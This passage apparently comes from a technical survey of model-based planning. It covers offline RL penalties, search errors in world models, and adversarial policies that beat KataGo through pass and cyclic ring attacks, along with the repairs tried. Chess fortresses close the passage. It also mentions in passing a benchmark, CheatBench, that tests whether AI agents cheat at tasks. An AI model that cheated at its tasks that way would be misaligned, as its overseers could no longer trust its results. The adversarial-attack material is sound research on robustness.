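*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) uses a stricter rule than MOPO. It divides all combinations of state and action into known and unknown, and if the agent enters an unknown one, the imagined game ends with a large penalty. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), MOReL trains several models and treats a combination as unknown if any two models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. MOPO's milder penalty lets an agent pass briefly through uncertain states to reach better ones.

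Both methods depend on the model's errors showing up as uncertainty. If several models learn the same mistake from the same data, their predictions agree and the penalty stays small, as happened with the drafting evaluators that learned from leaked results. But Yu and colleagues found that an older method, MBPO, did surprisingly well without any penalty, so exploitation is not inevitable even with offline data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applied MOPO's approach to real robots.

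### Search errors in recent world models

Many recent robot planners use a world model that predicts a compressed description of the next camera image. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T) and on two navigation tasks. The usual planner has no policy network. For Push-T, one model's planner draws 300 random plans, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, draws new plans similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. Selecting so heavily for high predicted scores seems likely to exploit the model's errors.

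Yet many of the failures happened because the planner missed good plans. Two of the models read actions in blocks of five. The standard planner drew each action independently, so the five tended to cancel out, whereas actions in the training data changed slowly. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per block and used it for all five. With the same models and amount of search, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts.

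Yin and colleagues infer that at least 55% of the original failures came from the search, and that the models made success impossible in at most 5.1% of attempts. These figures don't show that exploitation is rare, because a failure counts as a search error if the planner picks a plan that the model overrates and another planner would have avoided it. Their change did harm the results of one planner, which carries out a single sampled plan. After the change, 35.4% of that planner's five-step movements on Push-T went beyond the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for the standard planner.

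Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, found a small example that looks more like exploitation. Chen varied how many times a program revised one plan on Push-T, using two models in each of eight scenes. The program succeeded in 9 of the 16 cases with 4 revisions, 8 with 8 revisions and 7 with 12. In one case, more revisions turned a success into a failure even though they cut the predicted distance from the goal, by the model's own measure, from 19.7 to 10.3. But both losses occurred in the same scene, and Chen notes that other causes are possible, including later decisions.

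A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it supports planning. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits each model's error into a part shared by all the plans under comparison and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the part that differs led to better choices of plan than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. This fits the reasoning behind value-equivalent models, which are trained to predict what affects the decision. Min and colleagues have not yet confirmed that training a model this way improves results when a planner acts on its choices.

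Other work improves how the search combines its estimates. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) runs many passes through the tree in parallel. If several passes reach the same leaf, the method counts the network's score only once, since a repeated score adds no new information. It also gives less weight to bad outcomes the agent can avoid. Suppose nine visits score 0.5 and a tenth steps off a cliff and scores −1. An ordinary average falls to 0.35, although the agent would never take that step. The method lowers the weight of the tenth visit as soon as its score comes in.

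In 9×9 Go, each of these refinements made the program stronger. But the proofs assume exact rules, so the method's success in Go and chess is little evidence of how well it works with learned rules. The search would give less weight to a mistaken prediction of disaster, just as it would to a correct one. The researchers also note that a result the search estimates to be better may not actually be better.

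### Fresh data, short horizons and replanning

Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned from one batch of random games and then practised in imagined games of up to 2,100 steps. MuZero keeps collecting data from its own play. Its searches typically extend at most a few dozen moves ahead, follow a learned prior, and start again from the real position after every move. The two systems differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each safeguard contributes, but other studies examine the safeguards more closely.

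Training on new data can correct the model errors that planning exposes. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes a planner that repeatedly adjusts its actions to improve the predicted outcome, which tends to lead it away from the expert behaviour in the training data. The paper proposes correcting the trajectories that the planner produces and training the model on them. Ha and Schmidhuber had suggested a similar cycle for harder tasks, in which the controller returns to the real game to collect new observations.

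Short horizons limit how far errors can build up. If a model has a 2% chance of a serious error at each step, a five-step plan contains one about 10% of the time and a 50-step plan about 64% of the time. MBPO, the method that MOPO extends, therefore imagines only short sequences, each starting from a real recorded state. Hamrick and colleagues found that searching only two steps ahead during training was enough to learn a strong policy in most of their tasks, and gave reasonable results even in Go. But a shorter search, while depending less on the model, depends more on the value network, which has to evaluate everything beyond the horizon.

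A prior keeps the search near actions in the model's training data. *WorldPlanner* (2025) uses a prior learned from unstructured play to guide MCTS on real robots. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidate plans near the robot's existing policy, and reports that this reduces exploitation of the model's errors but doesn't eliminate it.

Replanning replaces the predicted state with the real one before prediction errors grow. The planner in *Back on Track* carries out only the first part of each plan before handing back control. *OPINE-World* (2026) learns the rules of unfamiliar games as a computer program. It abandons a plan as soon as a prediction fails, then collects more data to correct the rules.

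Yin and colleagues measured the benefit of replanning on their navigation tasks. With two of the models, the standard planner failed in 179 of 600 attempts after carrying out one plan, but in only 33 when it could plan three times. Replanning helped much less on Push-T, where failures with one model fell only from 23 to 19 in 150 attempts. A new observation gives the planner the block's current position, but the next plan can fail in the same way if the model or the search repeats its mistake.

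## Go positions that networks misjudge even with deep search

KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, so its search, unlike MuZero's, never includes an illegal position. Its network can still misjudge legal positions, and in some of them even millions of visits don't correct the mistake. Most known cases concern which stones a player can capture.

### Capture, liberties and living groups

Stones of one colour connected along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

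A group is alive if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both, but a stone in one eye has no liberties while the other is open. A group is dead if the opponent can capture it whatever its owner does. Players usually leave dead stones on the board, since capturing them at once gains little. Judging whether a group is alive therefore means predicting future moves, and a player who predicts wrongly can lose many points. Losing a group of 40 stones shifts the score by about 80 points, because the opponent gains every point that the owner loses.

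### Ladders and capturing races

A ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns. The attacker reduces a group to one liberty, the defender extends it to get a second, and the attacker fills one of the two, repeating the same shape one step further along a diagonal. The attacker captures the group if it runs into the edge of the board, but if it reaches a friendly stone, it escapes and leaves the attacker with weak, scattered stones. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide the fight dozens of moves before the ladder reaches it.

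Human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead in a ladder (Facebook AI, 2019). Facebook AI's engine, ELF OpenGo, learned ladders slowly, and *ELF OpenGo* (2019) says that it "never fully mastered" them. The developers tested it on 100 ladder positions. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 rollouts generally helped, but the engine still made mistakes, according to an extract in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*.

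Most Go networks consist largely of convolutional layers, each of which combines information from every point with information from its eight neighbours. A few layers can recognise a local pattern, but information needs at least 18 layers to cross the board this way. To judge a ladder, the network also has to compute where the zigzag leads and what is there.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, measured how much information about ladders two networks encoded. They froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict whether the defender would escape. With a purely convolutional network, the prediction was right for 59% of ladders. With a network that also had Transformer blocks, which relate distant points directly, it was right for 80%. Uncertain answers counted as wrong, so 59% is further above chance than it seems.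 Both networks were small and were trained on human games, so the figures don't apply directly to KataGo.

Search helps with ladders because they hardly branch. But each visit adds only one position, so reaching the end of a 40-move ladder takes at least 40 visits along the same line, and the search will abandon that line if the network rates it poorly. Wang and colleagues report that engines still misjudge ladders even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo's developers solved the problem with a hand-written routine that works out the ladders and passes the results to the network as input, which they could do only because they knew about the weakness.

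Networks can also misjudge capturing races, in which two neighbouring groups each lack two eyes and each player tries to fill the other group's liberties first. If both groups have five liberties and share none, the player to move wins by one move. A network that miscounts by one can predict the wrong winner, and a search may need nine more moves to reveal the mistake. KataGo receives liberty counts as input because engines sometimes overlooked the immediate capture of a very large group.

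KataGo can lose a winning position that requires a long sequence of moves, even when each move is easy. Wang and colleagues built a position in which Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by joining two columns whenever White threatens to separate them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games, probably because a single missed reply loses the game.

### Adding stones that change nothing

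The positions in these examples are difficult or artificial. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for errors close to ordinary positions instead. They took positions from real games, added one stone or one of each colour where the extra stones should make no difference, and checked whether the engine's evaluation or choice of move became badly wrong.

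To make sure the added stones were meaningless, the researchers placed them only in territory that one player already controlled. They also used KataGo with 800 simulations as an examiner, and required that each added stone change its estimated chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points compared with passing. Because the new stones could cause the examiner to misjudge the position too, the researchers made its search include the move it had rated best in the original position.

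Three amateur players then reviewed 100 of the altered positions. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them, and agreed about the other 10 after longer thought. When an engine without search had chosen a losing move, the amateurs could always recognise the mistake once they saw the original move. They recognised only 70% of the mistakes the engine made with search, because these were subtler.

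Lan and colleagues tested four engines without search on 99 games. By adding up to two stones, they found a serious error in 92% to 100% of the games, depending on the engine and the type of error. The table shows how often they found such errors in KataGo with different amounts of search, in 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. An evaluation counted as wrong if it was off by at least 50 percentage points, and a move counted as wrong if it gave up at least that much.

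| Simulations per move | Wrong evaluation, up to two stones | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 21% | 68% |

According to the paper's abstract, KataGo played a losing move in 58% of these games with 50 simulations. But in the detailed results, KataGo's evaluation was wrong in 58% and it played a losing move in 68%.

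These percentages are the share of games in which the attack worked in at least one position. An average game offered about 600,000 altered positions to try, so such errors could be very rare and still turn up in most games. With 50 simulations, the attack also had to try many more positions than it did against the bare network. The experiment doesn't show how KataGo would do with the thousands of visits it normally uses in strong play.

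Part of the problem was the order of the moves. The network's input includes the most recent moves as well as the stones on the board, and the added stones appeared in it as the latest moves. Lan and colleagues averaged the policy over two versions of the history that ended with different moves. This reduced the attack's success rate against the bare network from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

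Wang and colleagues object that the altered history is unrealistic because it implies that KataGo has just chosen a pointless move. They add that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to lead an engine into these positions. Their results show that serious errors occur in positions close to ordinary play, but finding them took a search separate from the engine's own.

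### Training an adversary against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues' adversary, by contrast, could only place its own stones or pass, so it had to use legal moves to reach positions that KataGo misjudged.

The adversary was an AlphaZero-style program whose network was much smaller than KataGo's and started from random weights. It played against a fixed KataGo network and learned only from positions where it was its own turn, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

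Its search also differed from the search used in ordinary self-play. It used its own network and a version of PUCT on its own turns, but drew a move at random from KataGo's policy on KataGo's turns. This is an exact model of KataGo's play without search, but only a rough one of its play with search. The researchers did not use KataGo's weights.

The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so it started against early KataGo networks without search. It moved on to a stronger network each time it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network, the researchers gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move.

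### The pass attack

The first successful strategy relied on how a game of Go ends. After both players pass, humans agree on which stones are dead and remove them. These games instead use a version of Tromp-Taylor scoring, which removes only the stones that a simple algorithm can prove are dead. An empty region that still touches stones of both colours counts for neither player.

The adversary secured one corner and scattered a few stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. A human would call the scattered stones dead, but under the computer rules they kept KataGo from scoring the empty points around them. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won. Against KataGo without search, the adversary won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's final estimates put it ahead by an average of 134 points,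 but it lost by an average of 86 after passing.

Lan and colleagues argued that this hardly counts as beating KataGo, because people normally remove dead stones before scoring, and KataGo would then win. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules, received them as input, and had its options for human-style play switched off. The attack is therefore fair evidence of an evaluation error, even if it would never win a game between people.

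But it is weak evidence about deep search. The adversary won only 15% of its games when KataGo used 8 visits per move, and could not exploit it at all with 32 or more. A likely reason is that two passes end the game, so searching two moves ahead is enough to find the exact result.

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost every game against this version, so they trained a new adversary.

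### The cyclic attack

The new adversary found a strategy that did not depend on passing or on unusual scoring. Its usual course is as follows.

1. The adversary places a small group in an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside, often over more than 100 moves, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
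4. The adversary fills the ring's liberties. KataGo could still save the ring by connecting it to a living group or by capturing some of the stones around it, but it sees no need to.
5. The adversary captures the ring and gains enough points to win.

Wang and colleagues describe one game in which KataGo used 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary started building the inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved its stones until the adversary played move 189, and the researchers think a person with a few months' experience might have found out how.

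The sample games on FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* show how much the result depends on the ring. In the games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the adversary won by 89.5 to 167.5 points, but when the attack failed, it lost by as much as 282.5.

### Why the network thinks the ring is safe

In the discussion below the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu, who created KataGo, offers an explanation for why networks misjudge ring-shaped groups. A convolutional network can count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties to it. This works for a line of stones or a group with branches, but in a ring the total can come back to where it started, and the network counts the same liberties again. A ring with 8 liberties might then look as safe as a group with 16 or 24.

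A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted. That is harder to learn, and training did little to reinforce it. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the ring itself matters by changing one or two stones to break it. They chose positions where this didn't change the best move or the groups' liberties, but the evaluations of many KataGo networks still changed dramatically. The post's author doubts that miscounting fully explains the errors, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replies that those problems contain no large ring, and he is over 70% confident in the general explanation.

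Ju and colleagues found further support by comparing their two networks, which each played 720 games against the adversary from positions that already had a ring on the board. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the network with Transformer blocks. The network's design therefore seems to matter, although a different design did not remove the weakness.

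### Results against deeper search

The table shows how the cyclic adversary did against the original KataGo, without the restriction on passing. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with 128 visits and that 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The results for 1 million and 10 million visits come from small samples, so the difference between them could be chance. A score of 72% in 50 games is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

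More search might also make KataGo lose less often for reasons unrelated to better judgement. For example, the adversary predicts KataGo's moves less accurately, and KataGo may build fewer rings. Wang and colleagues therefore tested KataGo on fixed positions. They took ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits per move and went back to its last chance to win in each. KataGo found a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. More search corrects this error when the trap is shallow enough.

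Those games came from an earlier version of the adversary. The final version learned to set deeper traps. Against KataGo with 10 million visits, the last chance to escape came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move and gave it 1 billion, but it chose a losing move in all five.

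### Why the search misses the danger

Eight moves is within reach of an engine that can follow some lines for dozens of moves, but nothing guides the search towards the capture. If the network rates the ring as safe, it gives equally high values to the position where KataGo defends and the position where KataGo plays elsewhere, so the search doesn't favour the defence. Averaging more scores doesn't help, because all the positions in which the ring is still on the board share the same error.

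The policy network makes this worse. Attacking a safe group wastes moves, so the network probably gives the adversary's attacking moves low priors. Suppose the capture takes four such moves, each with a prior of 1%, and KataGo's replies are predictable. As long as all the scores are similar, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the priors. It then tries the first attacking move in about one visit in 100, the first two in one in 10,000, and all four in one in 100 million. Actual priors vary by position, but low priors can keep even a very large search from finding a short sequence.

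Once the search reaches the capture, KataGo's estimate falls. This fits the sudden drops in KataGo's confidence, which often came one move before the capture. By then, the search has only one unlikely move left to find, but the ring can usually no longer be saved.

### Other engines and human players

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games against the engine Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both running at settings that Wang and colleagues consider superhuman. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. It plays ordinary Go at a beginner's level, with a rank of about 17 kyu from over 2,300 games on a public Go server.

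People can also learn the cyclic attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest available on the same server. Pelrine also beat that bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap. In the 2026 match in Seoul, by contrast, the world's top player used ordinary play against KataGo and won narrowly after receiving two stones.

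Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese engine FineArt in the same way. These engines all learned in broadly similar ways, which may explain why they made the same mistake. Wang and colleagues also report that, in separate work, an adversary developed by Timbers and colleagues beat a copy of AlphaZero in 65% of games when AlphaZero used 800 visits per move.

### Whether KataGo's own search is to blame

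The cyclic attack shows that an opponent can exploit a superhuman engine's evaluator even when the engine searches deeply. KataGo's search also chose the moves that built the ring of stones.

But there is little sign that KataGo's search steers games toward rings without an adversary. If it strongly steered games that way, rings should be common when KataGo plays itself. Wu infers that they appeared in far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of those games, because the network began to improve quickly once that share of training games started from ring positions. This evidence isn't conclusive, since an opponent with the same network would also overrate the ring and play to prevent it.

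The adversary's win rate fell as KataGo searched more, whereas it should have risen if search were the main cause of KataGo's losses. Search therefore did not make the error worse, although it failed to correct it often enough.

### The cost of finding the attack

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objects that the attack is weaker evidence about KataGo than it seems, because finding it took so much computing and so many queries to KataGo's network. The commenter argues that if someone trained a program against a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and a person used the results to win against him, it would be doubtful whether that person had really beaten Carlsen.

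Wang and colleagues estimate that training the cyclic adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, although an earlier version that used 7.6% already won 94% of its games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. An ordinary opponent is unlikely to do anything similar, which helps explain why the weakness stayed hidden for years. The objection is therefore a good reason not to expect such losses in normal play.

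It is a weaker defence against a deliberate attacker, who has to find the strategy only once. The post compares this to preparing for a chess match with a computer, which players do routinely. Pelrine learned the attack from the adversary's game records alone, some of which anyone can now download from FAR AI's website.

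## Attempts to repair the known weaknesses in Go

KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because its network rates a surrounded ring of stones as safe. Amateurs can easily see that the defence is to capture the weak group inside the ring before the opponent fills the ring's liberties. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to teach a network this defence.

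Researchers judged each repair by training new adversaries against the repaired network, using much the same method that had produced the original adversary. All three repaired networks beat the original adversary almost every time but lost to new ones.

### Training on hand-made attack positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the first repair in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions based on the attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring.

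The original adversary stopped winning, but when Wang and colleagues trained it further against a KataGo network from May 2023, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the strongest network of December 2023, which had received a year of adversarial training, and found two strategies that beat it.

The first was a "gift attack" that did not involve rings. The adversary led KataGo to offer it two stones for no reason. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but here that would have repeated an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary had arranged the stones so that, without the recapture, one of its dead groups came back to life. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, although KataGo is already superhuman at 64. KataGo fell for the trap even though the network's input marks the moves that the repetition rule forbids.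 The attack worked much less well against deeper search, probably because the trap is only a few moves long. Wu later found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, so the new training had not caused the error.

The second strategy was another cyclic attack, which won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a third adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

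The third adversary needed little new training because it started from the one that Wang and colleagues had trained a year earlier. The new training took 293 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor), or 0.7% of the roughly 41,500 used to train KataGo's network. Including all the adversary's earlier training, the share is 9%.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second repair repeats this exchange in rounds. Tseng and colleagues started with KataGo's 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo on 82% self-play games and 18% games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

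By the end of each round of defence training, KataGo usually won more than 95% of its games against that round's adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because those games were still in its training data. The training was therefore not just cycling between strategies that beat one another, as it might in rock paper scissors.

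After nine rounds of defence, the researchers trained the adversary one last time. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the adversary, including the earlier rounds, took 26% as much computing as training the final KataGo network. That network was also slightly weaker at ordinary Go, about 107 Elo points below the 2022 version at 4,096 visits.

The last adversary had learned from every intermediate version of KataGo, which an outside attacker might not have, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more without those versions. One won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and the other won 91% and 5%. The first led KataGo to build a ring held together by pairs of stones that an opponent normally can't separate. When it threatened to split one of the pairs, KataGo connected them and lost the whole ring on the next move.

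Both of these adversaries had stopped improving by the end of their training, but that is weak evidence that the repaired network is hard to beat when it searches deeply. The original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth-round adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so the repaired network still had such a weakness.

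### Why a known attack is cheap to stop

Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to beat the latest adversary took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. This ratio makes defence look easier than it is, because a defender who wants to prepare for unknown attacks has to find them first and so needs the compute for both, whereas an attacker needs only one strategy that works.

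A fixed adversary plays nearly the same way in every game, so KataGo sees many examples of one pattern and quickly learns the right response. But what it learns doesn't carry over well to other rings. From round to round, the adversary changed the size and shape of the group inside the ring, or the ring's position on the board. Each change was enough to make KataGo lose again, even though a person who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all.

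The attacker can also keep adjusting to a frozen network until an attack works. Tseng and colleagues suggest two remedies, neither of which they tested. One is to generate attacks faster, so that a network can train on many more of them. The other is to keep updating the network while someone is attacking it.

### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches (two points by two in this case) and relates distant patches directly. If networks misjudge rings because they evaluate the board by combining local patterns, a transformer might avoid the mistake.

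Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer through self-play that included no attack positions. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network but, given enough search, eventually played at the level of top professionals. With 65,536 visits per move, it won two of three games against professionals and reached ninth place on a public Go server.

The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The further training took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the 563 used to train the transformer. Including its earlier training, the adversary took more than four times as many GPU-days as the transformer. These ratios are much higher than for KataGo, mainly because the transformer had so little training, so they are not evidence that it was harder to attack.

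The transformer became vulnerable early in its training, and more self-play made it stronger at Go but also more likely to lose to the original adversary. The same happened to a small convolutional network trained for comparison. The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11×11 board, where this should be easier, which suggests that having too few layers (16) to judge a ring that spans a large board is not the only cause.

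### Mixing the two designs

Ju and colleagues combined convolutional and Transformer blocks in a network called ResTNet. The best arrangement placed a Transformer block after every two convolutional blocks. On a 9×9 board, a six-block network with this arrangement won 61% of its games against a set of KataGo networks. A network of six convolutional blocks won 55%, and a pure transformer of six blocks again did worst, winning 40%.

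On the full board, ResTNet cut the original adversary's success rate from 70% to 24% in games that began with a ring. Ju and colleagues also had the networks predict who would end up owning the stones in the ring, on a scale from −1 to +1. Always answering 0 would give a mean squared error of 1. The convolutional network's error was 2.58, which means it was often confidently wrong. ResTNet's was 1.07, a large improvement but still no better than always answering 0.

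The 24% is probably an underestimate of how often an attack could succeed, because the adversary had trained against KataGo and never adapted to ResTNet. Every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested lost mainly after the adversary had adapted to it.

Both full-board networks learned from a million human games. In *ResTNet*, an earlier version of the work, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) expect that self-play training could lower the success rate further. Such training could also raise the rate, as it did for Tseng and colleagues' transformer.

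### Possible causes of the weakness

Researchers have proposed three main causes: networks that rely on local patterns, self-play games with too little variety, and a general limit of deep learning.

Wu first suspected that the convolutional design was at fault, because a network that adds up liberties from stone to stone can count a ring's liberties more than once. Posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, he adds that large rings are often safe anyway, so this shortcut doesn't always cause an error even in the few games that contain one.

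The transformer also lost games, so convolution can't be the only cause. A transformer could still learn the same faulty shortcut for counting if the mistake rarely leads to a loss in its training games. ResTNet's results suggest that the network's design still affects how serious the error is.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since an engine that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore strange positions. KataGo's quick improvement after Wu added a few ring positions fits this explanation, as does the transformer's growing vulnerability during self-play.

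Self-play can't fully explain the weakness either. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues tested had learned only from human games, and it lost 70% of the games that began with a ring. Some of those losses may simply reflect weak play. But large rings are rare in human games too, so the shortage of examples may matter more than the source of the games.

Yet a large supply of examples was not enough in the nine-round experiment, where almost a fifth of the games were against an adversary that built rings. KataGo learned to handle the rings it met but did not learn a rule that covered new ones. This points towards the broadest explanation, that deep networks often fail to generalise from rare cases. Image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them.

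The existing experiments can't separate this explanation from the one about self-play. A useful test would be to train a Go engine against a large and varied population of opponents, which Tseng and colleagues recommend as a possible defence. If that engine still lost to new kinds of ring, lack of variety in training would be a less convincing explanation.

### How much the defences achieved

The table shows the adversaries' win rates at three levels of search by the defending network. The last column gives the total computing used to produce each adversary as a share of the total used to produce the network it attacked. Tseng and colleagues put this share at 10% for the original adversary, while Wang and colleagues estimated 14%.

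| Network | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
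| KataGo after nine rounds | Split pairs | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Opens by passing | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Transformer | Adapted original | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat when it searches deeply. The original adversary won 72% of its games against the undefended KataGo even when KataGo used 10 million visits. Against the defended networks, no adversary won more than 56% at 65,536 visits. Two of the new cyclic attacks almost stopped working between 512 and 4,096 visits, perhaps because a moderate search could correct the errors that remained after the extra training.

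Whether attacks also came to need more computing depends on whether we count the training of the adversaries they started from. In total, the adversaries that worked best against deep search took more computing to train than the original, which took about 2,200 GPU-days. But an attacker can start from an existing adversary, and the large-ring attack then takes only 293 GPU-days.

Tseng and colleagues wanted an engine that never loses through a blunder an ordinary player would avoid, but none of the defences achieved this. A human expert reproduced several of the new attacks. More search lowered the adversaries' win rates, but slowly. The defending network needed more extra search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to overcome a copy of itself that used a fixed amount of search, even though the adversaries play ordinary Go very badly.

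### KataGo in late 2026

KataGo has become considerably stronger since these tests. In May 2024 the project began releasing larger networks with 28 blocks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because their software would have needed extra work to run them. The project announced a 40-block network on its training website in April 2026 and began using it for self-play. By July it was the project's highest-rated network. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they don't measure resistance to adversaries.

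KataGo also released transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports that they give much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. These networks may handle rings better than Tseng and colleagues' transformer did, especially if they trained on KataGo's attack positions, but greater strength doesn't guarantee this. KataGo's *Extra Networks* (2025) describes a privately tuned network that is about as strong as the official ones in normal games but may lack some of their later corrections for blind spots. Those corrections continued through 2025.

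Older network designs also remain in use. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat at their tasks, uses a 2026 version of KataGo with an 18-block network, the design that Tseng and colleagues beat.

No one appears to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against KataGo's 28-block, 40-block or transformer networks, but earlier results suggest that such an attack would probably succeed at moderate search budgets. Against the 2023 and 2024 networks, no new adversary needed more than about 1,700 GPU-days of further training. An attack's chances against a deep search are much harder to predict, because some of the earlier attacks still worked at 65,536 visits and others had almost stopped working at 4,096.

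## Chess positions that engines misjudge

Chess engines, like Go engines, misjudge some positions that people find easy. The best-known kind is the fortress, in which the side with less material has a defence that the other side can't break. The game should end in a draw, but even after a very long search, an engine may score the position as an easy win for the side with more material.

### The Penrose puzzle

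In March 2017 the mathematician Roger Penrose and his new institute for the study of consciousness published a chess position that they expected people to find easy and computers hard. White is to move and has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5.

According to ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), the engine Fritz 13 put Black ahead by the equivalent of 31.72 pawns, and Houdini 5 by 24.91 after searching 34 plies. Stockfish 8 still had Black 28 pawns ahead after five minutes, reports Doggers, in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*

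The position is a draw because most of Black's pieces can't move. White's pawn on c6 keeps the black king off b7, and Black's queen, rooks and pawns block one another or run into White's pawns. Only Black's three bishops are free, and they all move on dark squares. White's pawns all stand on light squares, so the bishops can't attack them, and White's king is safe as long as it stays on light squares too.

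Play might go 1. Kd3 Bf6 2. Ke4 Bg5 3. Kf3 Be5. White's third move attacks the bishop on g3, and Black defends it from e5. Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) quotes Penrose's explanation that Black can always keep the bishops together this way, so neither side makes progress. After 50 moves by each player without a capture or a pawn move, either can claim a draw.

White can still lose by capturing a rook, which frees Black's other pieces, or by advancing the c6 pawn too early, which lets the black king out. White can win only if Black moves the bishops out of the way while White's king walks up the board to support the pawn.

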